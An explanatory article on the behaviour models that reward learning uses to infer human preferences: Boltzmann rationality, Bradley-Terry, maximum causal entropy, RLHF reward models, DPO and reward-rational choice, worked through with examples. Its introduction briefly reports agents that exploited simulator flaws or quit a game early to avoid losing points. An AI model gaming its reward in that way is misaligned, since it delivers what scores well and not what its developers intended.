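# Models of human behaviour for learning rewards from human feedback

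## What is a behaviour model, and why does inferring preferences require one?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what a person wants from what they do or say. It produces a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or step to represent what the person wants. Engineers can then train a machine to score well on that rule. They learn the rule from people because writing it by hand tends to go badly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives a household robot and a car in busy traffic as cases where the rule is hard to specify. It also describes agents that exploited flaws in their simulators, or quit a game early to avoid losing points, because the hand-written reward favoured doing so.

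A person can give evidence of their preferences by demonstrating a task, correcting a machine halfway through it, or saying which of two chatbot answers is better. Learning a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use on large language models, a program fits a reward to people's judgements and then trains a system on it. Papers in this field often call the learning system a "robot", even when it is only software. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) points out that all these methods need a model of how humans give feedback. This behaviour model is an assumed rule that maps a reward function to the behaviour a person with that reward would produce.

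### One biscuit, four readings

Someone eats a biscuit now instead of waiting for a meal. A learner wants to know which food this person values more, and it considers two hypotheses with equal prior probability. Either the meal is worth 2 and the biscuit 1, or the meal is worth 1 and the biscuit 2. Because the priors are equal they cancel, and Bayes' rule reduces to

$$P(\text{biscuit valued more} \mid \text{ate it}) = \frac{P(\text{ate it} \mid \text{biscuit valued more})}{P(\text{ate it} \mid \text{biscuit valued more}) + P(\text{ate it} \mid \text{meal valued more})}$$

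Everything on the right-hand side describes how this person turns values into choices. Here are four possible descriptions and what each implies.

| Behaviour model | Chance of eating the biscuit if it is worth more | Chance of eating the biscuit if the meal is worth more | Resulting probability that the biscuit is valued more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Boltzmann rationality, β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
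| Looks only at the present moment | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noisily picks the worse option | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, where $v$ is the option's value and β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. With β = 1, the person chooses an option worth 2 over one worth 1 with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.73. The person in the third row eats whatever is on the table. The meal is not there yet, so the person would make the same choice under either hypothesis, and the learner gets no information from it. The last row uses the Boltzmann formula with β = −1.

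More observations do not correct for a wrong behaviour model. Suppose the person takes the biscuit on ten separate days. With β = 1, each day multiplies the odds that the biscuit is the favourite by $e$, and the learner's probability for it rises above 99.99%. With β = −1, that probability falls below 0.01%, and under the present-moment model it stays at 50%. The choices also cannot show which model is right, because a Boltzmann-rational biscuit lover and a perverse meal lover eat biscuits at the same rate.

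### Running the model backwards

In general form, a behaviour model takes a reward function and returns a probability for each thing the person might do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, write it as a function $f$ from reward functions to policies, where a policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The learner inverts $f$. If $b$ is the observed behaviour and $P(R)$ the prior probability of a reward function $R$, then

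$$P(R \mid b) \propto P(b \mid R)\,P(R)$$

and the behaviour model supplies $P(b \mid R)$. When $b$ is a series of actions $a_i$ in situations $s_i$, that term is the product of all the $P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$, so the model comes in once for every single thing the person did. Maximum likelihood, the other common method, leaves out the prior and looks for the $R$ that makes $b$ most probable. Applied to the biscuit, it picks "biscuit" in the first two rows of the table and "meal" in the last, and in the third it has no grounds for picking either.

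A learner that takes the chosen thing to be the preferred thing is already using a behaviour model. That model is perfect rationality, the first row of the table, and it is a strong assumption about people. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner cannot recover the reward and the behaviour model together by favouring the simplest combination of the two.

What happens when the assumption is wrong? Say the person really behaves according to $g$ while the learner assumes $f$. In the setup of Skalse and Abate, a learner with unlimited data settles on a reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. So $R_h$ has to take up whatever $f$ gets wrong. Let the person value the meal more but eat the biscuit because it is there. A learner that assumes perfect rationality will find a reward function that fits every observation, and that reward function ranks the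 biscuit above the meal. (Even when $f$ is correct, some things stay hidden. Adding 5 to the value of both foods changes no choice, so watching choices cannot reveal it.)

Besides how carefully a person weighs the options, a behaviour model covers which actions were open to them, what they knew, and how far ahead they were planning. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, list the last three as things a learner can get wrong. If the learner's model wrongly includes an action the person could not take, the learner may conclude that the person badly wanted to avoid it.

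People seem to make these inferences all the time, and psychologists have measured them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes a solid wall stood in the way, and while the dot was going round it, participants rated A and B about equally likely. When the dot made the same movements in mazes where the wall had a gap offering a short cut to B, they rated B much lower, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

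The researchers then built a program that did the same thing by Bayes' rule, with a Boltzmann-rational planner as its behaviour model. When they let the dot change its goal now and then, the program's answers correlated at 0.97 with people's ratings. A version with one fixed goal reached 0.82. It could account for a detour only as noise, so it fitted best with a low β. A much cruder rule, that the goal is probably whatever the dot last moved towards, did almost as well as the best model, at 0.96, and only a few ambiguous trials separated them. The gap was a little wider in a second experiment on judgements made in hindsight (0.95 against 0.91). Because the experimenters had scripted the dots, the result is evidence about observers, not about whether people plan their own actions this way.

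### States, actions and values

The biscuit example involved a single choice, but most behaviour is a chain of choices in which each one changes what is possible next. Researchers describe such chains with a Markov decision process, which Baker and colleagues illustrate with golf. The *state* is everything relevant about the present situation: the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An *action* is a choice of club and shot. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state, and they are more spread out for a difficult shot than for an easy one. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the ball got there. Each shot has a reward of −1, because golfers want to take few shots.

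The *return* is the sum of rewards along the way, usually with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a meal worth 2 that arrives two steps from now has a present value of 1.62, which beats a biscuit worth 1 now. With γ = 0.5, the meal's present value is only 0.5, so a perfectly rational person will eat the biscuit even though they value the meal twice as much. The discount factor is therefore also part of the behaviour model, and a learner that assumes 0.9 when the true value is 0.5 will infer the wrong preferences from the choice.

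Three more quantities describe how well things are going and how good a decision is. The *state value* $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under some policy. If a good golfer needs three more strokes on average from a spot on the fairway, then the value of that spot is −3. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards. Suppose a safe shot also gives −3, while a shot across the lake gives −3.4 because the ball sometimes goes in. The *advantage* is the difference,

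$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

so the lake shot has an advantage of −0.4. Under an optimal policy the best action always has an advantage of zero and anything worse is negative. A perfect escape from a bunker thus has zero advantage, although a bunker is a bad place to be. State value is about the situation; advantage is about the decision.

In a chain of choices, a Boltzmann-rational person picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking that action and then acting optimally. Inferring the reward function from these choices takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to solve the whole planning problem to get $Q$ for each candidate reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists have dealt with the same problem,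 and discusses many ways to reduce that computation.

### Copying people and learning what they want

How much a wrong behaviour model matters depends on what the reward is for. One aim is to reproduce skilled behaviour, with the reward function serving only as a tool. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's own reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. The other aim is to learn what the person wants, in order to help them get it or to predict what they would do in new circumstances.

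Economists have long needed to infer preferences so that they can predict how people would respond to new policies. Denmark taxes new cars very heavily and has seldom varied the tax much, so past behaviour gives little evidence of what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences and then simulated the market under tax rates that had never existed. A model that had only learned to copy Danish car buyers would have had no examples of their choices under those rates.

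When a machine learns to copy a person, errors in the model can show up when its actions are compared with the person's. Inferred preferences can't be checked this way, because nobody observes a person's reward function directly. The algorithm gives no warning either. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the inferred reward is still well defined when people do not behave as the model assumes, but it need not be the one the person has.

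Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which a system predicts behaviour well but infers a badly wrong reward. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models this person as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A system that models the person as working towards the goal could predict all 100 days correctly, but small errors about the details might push it below 99%, making it less accurate than the first system. The first system's mistake only shows when a shortcut to the goal appears and the system predicts that the person will ignore it.

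The other example is meant to show that more varied data would not solve this problem. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking in almost any circumstances, even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that Bob values smoking therefore predicts his behaviour very well across those circumstances. It may still be false, because Bob may be addicted or in denial about the risks, and an assistant that kept offering him cigarettes would not be helping him.

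In an essay from the same series, Christiano concludes more generally that a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate that person. To do better than the person, by the person's own standards, the machine needs an explicit model of mistakes to identify which parts of the behaviour were mistaken. He calls that model "the main affair". He thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that what a person "really" wants is well defined in general, which would be a problem for every method in this field.

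A bad behaviour model can also prevent accurate copying. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) presents a simulated driver who attends to only part of the road. The researchers fitted a standard IRL model to the driver's behaviour, allowing extra rewards, the noise level and the discount rate to vary, but no setting captured what the driver did. In some cases, then, no reward function can make up for the wrong assumption, but the failure is at least visible.

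### Where the idea came from

The oldest line of work is in economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and drop all talk of mental states. Hendrik Houthakker and Sydney Afriat later showed how to derive a utility function, the economists' counterpart of a reward function, from consistent choices. If a preference is simply a pattern of choice, no behaviour model is needed. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) illustrates the usual objection with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly, so choices reveal preferences only together with beliefs. Economists have largely not followed Samuelson's proposal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006).

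The same problem then turned up in other fields. Econometricians worked on sequences of choices from the 1980s. In computer science, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces IRL to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell and to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Psychologists took up inverse planning in the same decade. IRL has since been applied at a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used 110 million trips to fit a 360-million-parameter reward function for routes. RLHF descends from work in 2011 by two separate groups, who had people compare pieces of behaviour instead of demonstrating them. People now usually cite a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as the start of RLHF, although the name came later. The most common way to turn comparisons into rewards, according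 to Kaufmann and colleagues, uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which is Boltzmann rationality for two options.

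## What does the standard model assume, and where does it come from?

Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most IRL algorithms use one of three behaviour models. These assume that the person acts optimally, is Boltzmann-rational, or pursues a mixture of reward and unpredictability (maximal causal entropy). The models differ mainly in how they assume people fall short of perfect behaviour.

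An optimal person never falls short. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the action value when the person acts perfectly afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The person takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$ in that state, and if several tie, the model doesn't specify how likely each one is.

This model gives a wrong turn probability zero under the true reward function, so a learner that sees one must look for another reward function that makes the wrong turn optimal. Sometimes the only reward functions that do so are useless, such as one that gives zero for everything. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, demonstrated the problem on a simulated helicopter. They added noise to the actions of a controller designed for hovering and recorded five flights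 of 100 steps. No cost function (a reward function with the sign reversed) made flights like these optimal, and searching for one produced a controller that performed poorly. When they inferred the cost function with maximum causal entropy instead, the resulting controller did at least as well as the noisy flights, and often better.

Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes and makes expensive ones rarer:

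$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

With two actions whose values differ by 1, the person takes the better one 52.5% of the time at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. These probabilities depend only on the product of β and the gap in value, so β = 1 with a gap of 5 also gives 99.3%. A value of β therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the units of reward. The same β also gives less reliable choices when there are many options. At β = 1, a person facing one action worth 1 and 99 actions worth 0 takes the better one less than 3% of the time.

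Under maximal causal entropy the person is after something slightly different. The entropy $H$ of a choice measures how unpredictable it is: zero if the person always does the same thing, and $\log n$ if they choose evenly among $n$ actions. The person follows the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right]$$

so they give up some reward to keep their actions varied, and α sets how much. Taken literally, this is an odd thing to want. Skalse and Abate defend it as a rough picture of someone who avoids plans that are easy to get wrong. Their example is a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. Missing a connection would cost more time than the faster route saves, so a traveller with limited powers of planning may prefer the direct train even where a perfect one would not.

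### Three derivations of the exponential

The standard model is one of many formulas that make better options more likely to be chosen. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen arguments for the two-option version alone. These arguments all lead to the same formula, but they rest on quite different assumptions about the person choosing.

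The psychologist R. Duncan Luce started in 1959 from a rule about menus. Let $p_T(i)$ be the probability of choosing option $i$ from a full menu $T$, and $p_S(i)$ the probability of choosing it from a shorter menu $S$. Luce's choice axiom is

$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}$$

Suppose a customer picks soup 50% of the time, salad 30% and pie 20%. If the pie runs out, the axiom requires the customer to pick soup 62.5% of the time and salad 37.5%, which keeps the odds between them at five to three. To get the Boltzmann formula, we give each option a strength $w_i = \kappa\, p_T(i)$, where κ is any positive constant. The constant cancels, so $p_S(i) = w_i / \sum_{k \in S} w_k$ on every menu $S$. If we then define the value of an option as $v_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\log w_i$, $w_i$ becomes $e^{\beta v_i}$.

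The axiom guarantees that each option has some strength, and the exponential appears only because the derivation defines value as the logarithm of strength. The derivation does not show that this value is the reward a machine ought to maximise, so reward learning needs that as a separate assumption.

The axiom requires that a person's odds of choosing soup over salad not depend on what else is on the menu, a condition with well-known counterexamples. Luce thought it more plausible for simple decisions. In complex ones, he expected people to narrow down the options in stages, with a result that depends on how they group the options. This is a difficulty for IRL, which often treats a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced.

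Another derivation puts the randomness in the person's perception. Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people perceive the strength of each option with some error and choose whichever seems strongest at that moment. Thurstone's errors followed a normal distribution. Boltzmann rationality results if they follow a Gumbel distribution instead, which is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The probability that the perceived value of option $i$ falls below $x$ is then

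$$F_i(x) = \exp\left(-w_i e^{-\beta x}\right), \qquad w_i = e^{\beta v_i}$$

up to a shift that is the same for every option. For option $i$ to win with a perceived value of $x$, it must land on $x$ while every other option lands below. The density of the first event is the derivative of $F_i$, and the probability of the rest is the product of the other $F_k$. Multiplying them adds up the exponents, and with $W = \sum_k w_k$ the total probability is

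$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \beta w_i e^{-\beta x} \exp\left(-W e^{-\beta x}\right) dx = \frac{w_i}{W}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula again, and β is now the inverse of the spread of the errors. The derivation requires the person's errors to be independent across options and to have the same spread for each. If two options share a feature that the person misjudges, their errors are correlated and the derivation fails.

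Hamilton and colleagues describe an argument for expecting Gumbel errors that Thompson and Singh made in 1967. Suppose a sensation results from many small stimuli. If the sensation is their average, the errors are close to normal and Thurstone's model is right. If it is the strongest of them, the errors follow one of three extreme-value distributions, of which the Gumbel is the most notable. All three lead to the two-option version of the Boltzmann formula.

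In practice the two models usually fit data about equally well, but their predictions differ when the gap in value between the options is large. If the errors have the same spread in both models and β = 1, a person facing a gap of 5 chooses the worse option 0.7% of the time under Gumbel errors and 0.3% under normal errors. For a gap of 10, the probabilities are about one in 22,000 and one in 57 million. A learner that assumes normal errors would therefore revise its estimate of the reward function much more after seeing someone choose an option it had thought far worse.

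Daniel McFadden developed the version that econometricians use in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Economists usually interpret the random term as part of the value that the person knows about but the researcher cannot see. For example, a bad knee might make the stairs unattractive. This matters for reward learning because if the random term is misperception, a surprising choice is a mistake that a helpful machine might correct, but if it is hidden value, the person chose correctly and the machine should not interfere. Both interpretations give the same choice probabilities, so choices alone are not enough to tell which is right. McFadden observed in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) that people can use or misuse the formula without reference to any theory of choice.

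Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from how well the person does on average. Suppose the person's expected reward falls short of the best available, $r_{\max}$, by an amount ε. Many patterns of choice fit that description. With options worth 2, 1 and 0 and a shortfall of 0.5, the person might take the best and the middle option half the time each, or take the best option three quarters of the time and the worst otherwise. The principle of maximum entropy tells the modeller to pick the most unpredictable distribution that fits, so as not to build in further assumptions. That means maximising $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ subject to $\sum_i p_i r_i = r_{\max} - \varepsilon$ and $\sum_i p_i = 1$. With Lagrange multipliers β and μ on the two constraints, setting the derivative for each $p_i$ to zero gives

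$$-\log p_i - 1 + \beta r_i + \mu = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_i \propto e^{\beta r_i}$$

In the example, β is 0.83 and the person takes the three options 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6% of the time. Each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. As the shortfall approaches zero, β goes to infinity. A shortfall equal to that of random choice gives β = 0, and a larger one makes β negative, as for the person who noisily picked the worse food in the biscuit example.

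Jeon and colleagues conclude that Boltzmann rationality is equivalent to Herbert Simon's satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. That seems too strong. Someone who satisfices does not knowingly take an option below their threshold. In this derivation only the average has to reach the threshold, and the person takes the worst option 11.6% of the time. Maximum entropy is also a rule about what the modeller should assume when they know little else. It describes a person only if their mistakes have no pattern beyond how much reward they lose on average. Luce doubted that the principle suits the study of choice.

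The derivations also differ on what stays constant when a person moves to a new task. β stays constant if the person's errors of perception have a constant spread, but it can change if their shortfall is constant. For example, a shortfall of 0.27 means β = 1 when the two options differ by 1, and β = 0.36 when they differ by 10.

Ortega and Braun, cited in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018), make a related argument. In their account, it takes effort to work out which options are good. The person starts out indifferent and uses effort to shift their choice probabilities away from that starting point, and the Boltzmann formula gives the best trade-off between reward and effort. This is at least a claim about the person, but it yields the exponential only if the effort grows with relative entropy, one measure of how far the probabilities have moved.

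### Whole trajectories or single actions

In a one-off choice there is only one place to put the exponential. In a chain of choices, the modeller can apply it to each action, as in the formula at the start of this section, or to the whole trajectory. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did the latter. If $R(\zeta)$ is the total reward along a trajectory ζ and chance plays no part, their model is

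$$P(\zeta) \propto e^{R(\zeta)}$$

The formula began as a principled way to choose among the many distributions over paths that match an expert's behaviour on average, not as a theory of how people decide.

They illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 share their first road and then split, while route 3 is separate from the start. The trajectory form gives each route a probability of one third. In the action form, the driver chooses evenly between the two first roads and, on the shared road, chooses evenly again where it splits, so routes 1 and 2 get 25% each and route 3 gets 50%. A route loses probability just because it branches more often, and the probabilities are different for the return trip from B to A.

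The researchers compared the two forms on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 7,403 trips for testing. The most likely route under the trajectory form shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action form and 72.4% for the fastest route. The trajectory form was significantly better than the action form, but choosing between them mattered less than learning the drivers' preferences at all.

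Roads lead where the map shows, so that test involved no chance. When actions have random results, Ziebart and colleagues multiply $e^{R(\zeta)}$ by the probability of the random events along the trajectory. Take a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that yields +2 or −2 at even odds. Both have an expected reward of 0, so under the action form with β = 1 the person gambles 50% of the time. In the trajectory form the safe action has weight $e^0 = 1$ and the gamble has weight

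$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-2} \approx 3.76$$

The person therefore gambles with probability 3.76/4.76, or 79%. The exponential raises the weight on the win far more than it lowers the weight on the loss, so the person acts as if they could partly control the outcome.

A learner with this model would misread an ordinary person. If someone who is indifferent to the gamble takes it half the time, the learner, which expected 79%, can explain the difference only by lowering its estimate of each outcome's value by about 1.3. The 2008 formula relies on an approximation that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, which is plainly false for a gamble. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the original derivation for random environments heuristic and offer a more general one.

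Maximal causal entropy was the repair. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that people choose an action before they know how chance will turn out, so a model must not let future states influence earlier actions. (Hence "causal".) The policy that maximises their objective is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha}$$

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha}\right]$$

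so 1/α plays the part of β. The model now averages over chance events before it takes the exponential, so the gamble has weight $e^0 = 1$, the same as the safe action, and the person takes it half the time. The logarithm of the sum is a softened maximum, slightly higher than the value of the best action, and higher still if there are several good ones. With an ordinary maximum in its place, $Q_{\text{soft}}$ turns into $Q^*$.

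In the example with three routes, the softened maximum adds $\log 2$ to the value of the road that leads to two of them. The driver takes that road two thirds of the time, so each route is chosen one third of the time.

| Behaviour model (β = 1, α = 1, no discounting) | Routes 1, 2 and 3 | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | any split | anything from 0 to 100% |
| Boltzmann, over actions | 25%, 25%, 50% | 50% |
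| Boltzmann, over trajectories | 33% each | 79% |
| Maximal causal entropy | 33% each | 50% |

Under maximal causal entropy, people prefer states with many available actions, even if those actions all lead to the same outcome. This is an odd prediction from a model that otherwise seems to combine the advantages of both other forms. In the action form of Boltzmann rationality, people may make a mistake at any step, but $Q^*$ gives the value of each action assuming they make no mistakes afterwards. Someone who might slip therefore sees no more risk in walking along a cliff edge than someone who never slips. Cundy and Filan describe a variant in which people account for their own future mistakes, but it does not always give a unique policy.

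### The two-option case and how developers train reward models

When a person compares two items, A and B, the Boltzmann formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r_A}}{e^{\beta r_A} + e^{\beta r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma\big(\beta(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Ernst Zermelo had published it in work on chess in 1928, well before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, and the Elo ratings of chess players are a close relative. The trouble with gambles does not arise when both items are already finished, as two chatbot answers are.

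In RLHF for language models, a person sees a prompt $x$ and two answers, and prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The reward model is a neural network $r_\theta$ that scores an answer to a prompt. Developers adjust it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

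The coefficient β is no longer needed because the network can scale its scores up or down instead. The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred answer 1 point lower. The gradient on the two scores is proportional to the probability the network assigned to the rejected answer, so surprising judgements change the scores most.

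The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the loss. A poem that scores 7 for one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a recipe that scores 5 for another. If one answer always beats another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so no finite gap minimises it.

Published methods for training language models still rely heavily on this formula. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF reward models as a prominent application. Evaluators also use the formula to rank language models, treating each model as a player and each preference between two answers as a match. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls it the "foundational preference model for RLHF" and says that the standard RLHF pipeline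 underlies GPT-4, Claude and other leading models.

Some methods drop the reward model and keep the behaviour model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In ordinary RLHF, the policy earns reward $r$ and pays a penalty of strength λ for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model as it was before this stage. (Papers tend to call this penalty β as well, but it has nothing to do with human rationality.) The best policy under that arrangement is

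$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels $Z(x)$, because it is the same for both answers. Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons. If people do not choose as Bradley and Terry's formula predicts, DPO has the same problem.

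Raheja and Pochhi sort the main methods by their model of preferences. Ordinary RLHF, DPO and its simpler variant SimPO use Bradley-Terry. Three others depart from it. Identity preference optimisation aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, which stops the gap from growing without limit. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels and uses ideas from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. ORPO compares the odds the language model gives each answer. The survey also lists GRPO under Bradley-Terry, but GRPO is only a way of training a policy on a reward. That reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, in which case there is no human choice to model.

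Both surveys cover published methods, so they are good evidence that Bradley-Terry is the default in the literature but weaker evidence of what any one company does today.

### What the model takes for granted

Some of these assumptions belong to the Boltzmann formula in general, and some only matter for demonstrations.

- A single number captures how much the person values an option, whatever it is up against. The odds then multiply: if A beats B two to one and B beats C three to one, A must beat C six to one. Preferences can never run in a circle, though Raheja and Pochhi note that people's sometimes do.
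- Adding or removing other options leaves the odds between two options unchanged.
- Only the difference in value counts, so telling 1 from 2 is exactly as hard as telling 101 from 102.
- Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, and mistakes do not lean in any direction unrelated to reward, such as towards longer answers.
- One β fits every question and, in the usual reward model, every person who answers.
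- Someone giving a demonstration knows what their actions lead to and discounts the future at the rate the learner assumes. By Skalse and Abate's analysis, even mild errors about either can badly distort the inferred reward.
- In the action form, that person has also solved the whole planning problem, since the formula needs $Q^*$, and slips only at the moment of acting.
- People choose what they value, and are not choosing in order to teach the machine, please it or mislead it.
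- The learner knows which options the person was choosing from. This is easy with two answers on a screen and much harder when someone grabs a robot's arm.

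## How can one model interpret demonstrations, corrections, commands and an off switch?

The Boltzmann formula needs a list of options and a value for each one. When a person shoves a robot's arm, nobody has listed the other shoves they might have given, and a reward function that scores trajectories doesn't assign a value to a shove. Jeon and colleagues propose a way to supply both the options and their values, which they call reward-rational choice.

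The modeller specifies two things. The *choice set* $\mathcal{C}$ contains everything the person could have done, whether or not anyone showed them the options. The *grounding function* ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, either a single trajectory or a probability distribution over several. The person then picks option $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

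This is ordinary Boltzmann choice, with the value of each option set to the expected reward of the behaviour it stands for. As β goes to infinity, each piece of feedback becomes a constraint that the chosen option's value is at least as high as every other option's.

| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
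| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent by that push |
| Off switch | Switch off, or do nothing | Staying put until time runs out, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person could have given | All trajectories that comply, each equally likely |
| Hand-written reward | Every reward function the designer could have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environment |
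| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | All the past human behaviour that ends in that state |

### What each kind of feedback rules out

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the recipe with a small grid world that has a rug between the start and the goal. The reward is a weighted sum of three features (being on the rug, getting the rug dirty, and reaching the goal), and the learner has to find the weights.

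In the *comparison*, both trajectories reach the goal, but one goes over the rug. If the person prefers the one that avoids the rug, the learner can discard every set of weights that rewards being on the rug, which is half of the possibilities, but it learns nothing about the goal. A person who gives a *demonstration* that goes round the rug is choosing from every possible trajectory, including ones that brush the edge of the rug and ones that never reach the goal. The demonstration therefore also rules out weights that reward a dirty rug or penalise reaching the goal.

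For a *physical correction*, the learner has to work out what a push at one moment implies for the rest of the movement. It takes the trajectory closest to the original plan that passes through the point the person pushed to, using a distance measure that spreads the change smoothly over neighbouring moments. The start and end stay fixed, so in the rug world every possible correction still ends at the goal. A correction therefore gives the learner the same information as a demonstration, except about the goal.

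The *off switch* provides evidence about whether the person prefers the robot's plan to stopping. Suppose the person switches the robot off just as it is about to cross the rug on its way to the goal. They preferred a robot that stands still and never arrives, so the learner can rule out every reward function in which the reward for reaching the goal outweighs the penalty for crossing the rug. Switching off doesn't show whether the person would have liked a detour. By the same formula, leaving the switch alone is evidence that the plan is better than stopping, but only if the person was watching, because otherwise "switch off" was not in their choice set.

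What a robot can infer from an *instruction* depends largely on which other instructions the person could have given. A robot that never moves complies perfectly with "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted a motionless robot would have told it to stay still. The sum over other instructions in the denominator captures this. That person is more likely to say "Stay still", which stands for exactly the behaviour they want, than "Do not go into the water", which stands for a mixture of trajectories that mostly move. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues note that their formula for language is equivalent to a standard model of it.

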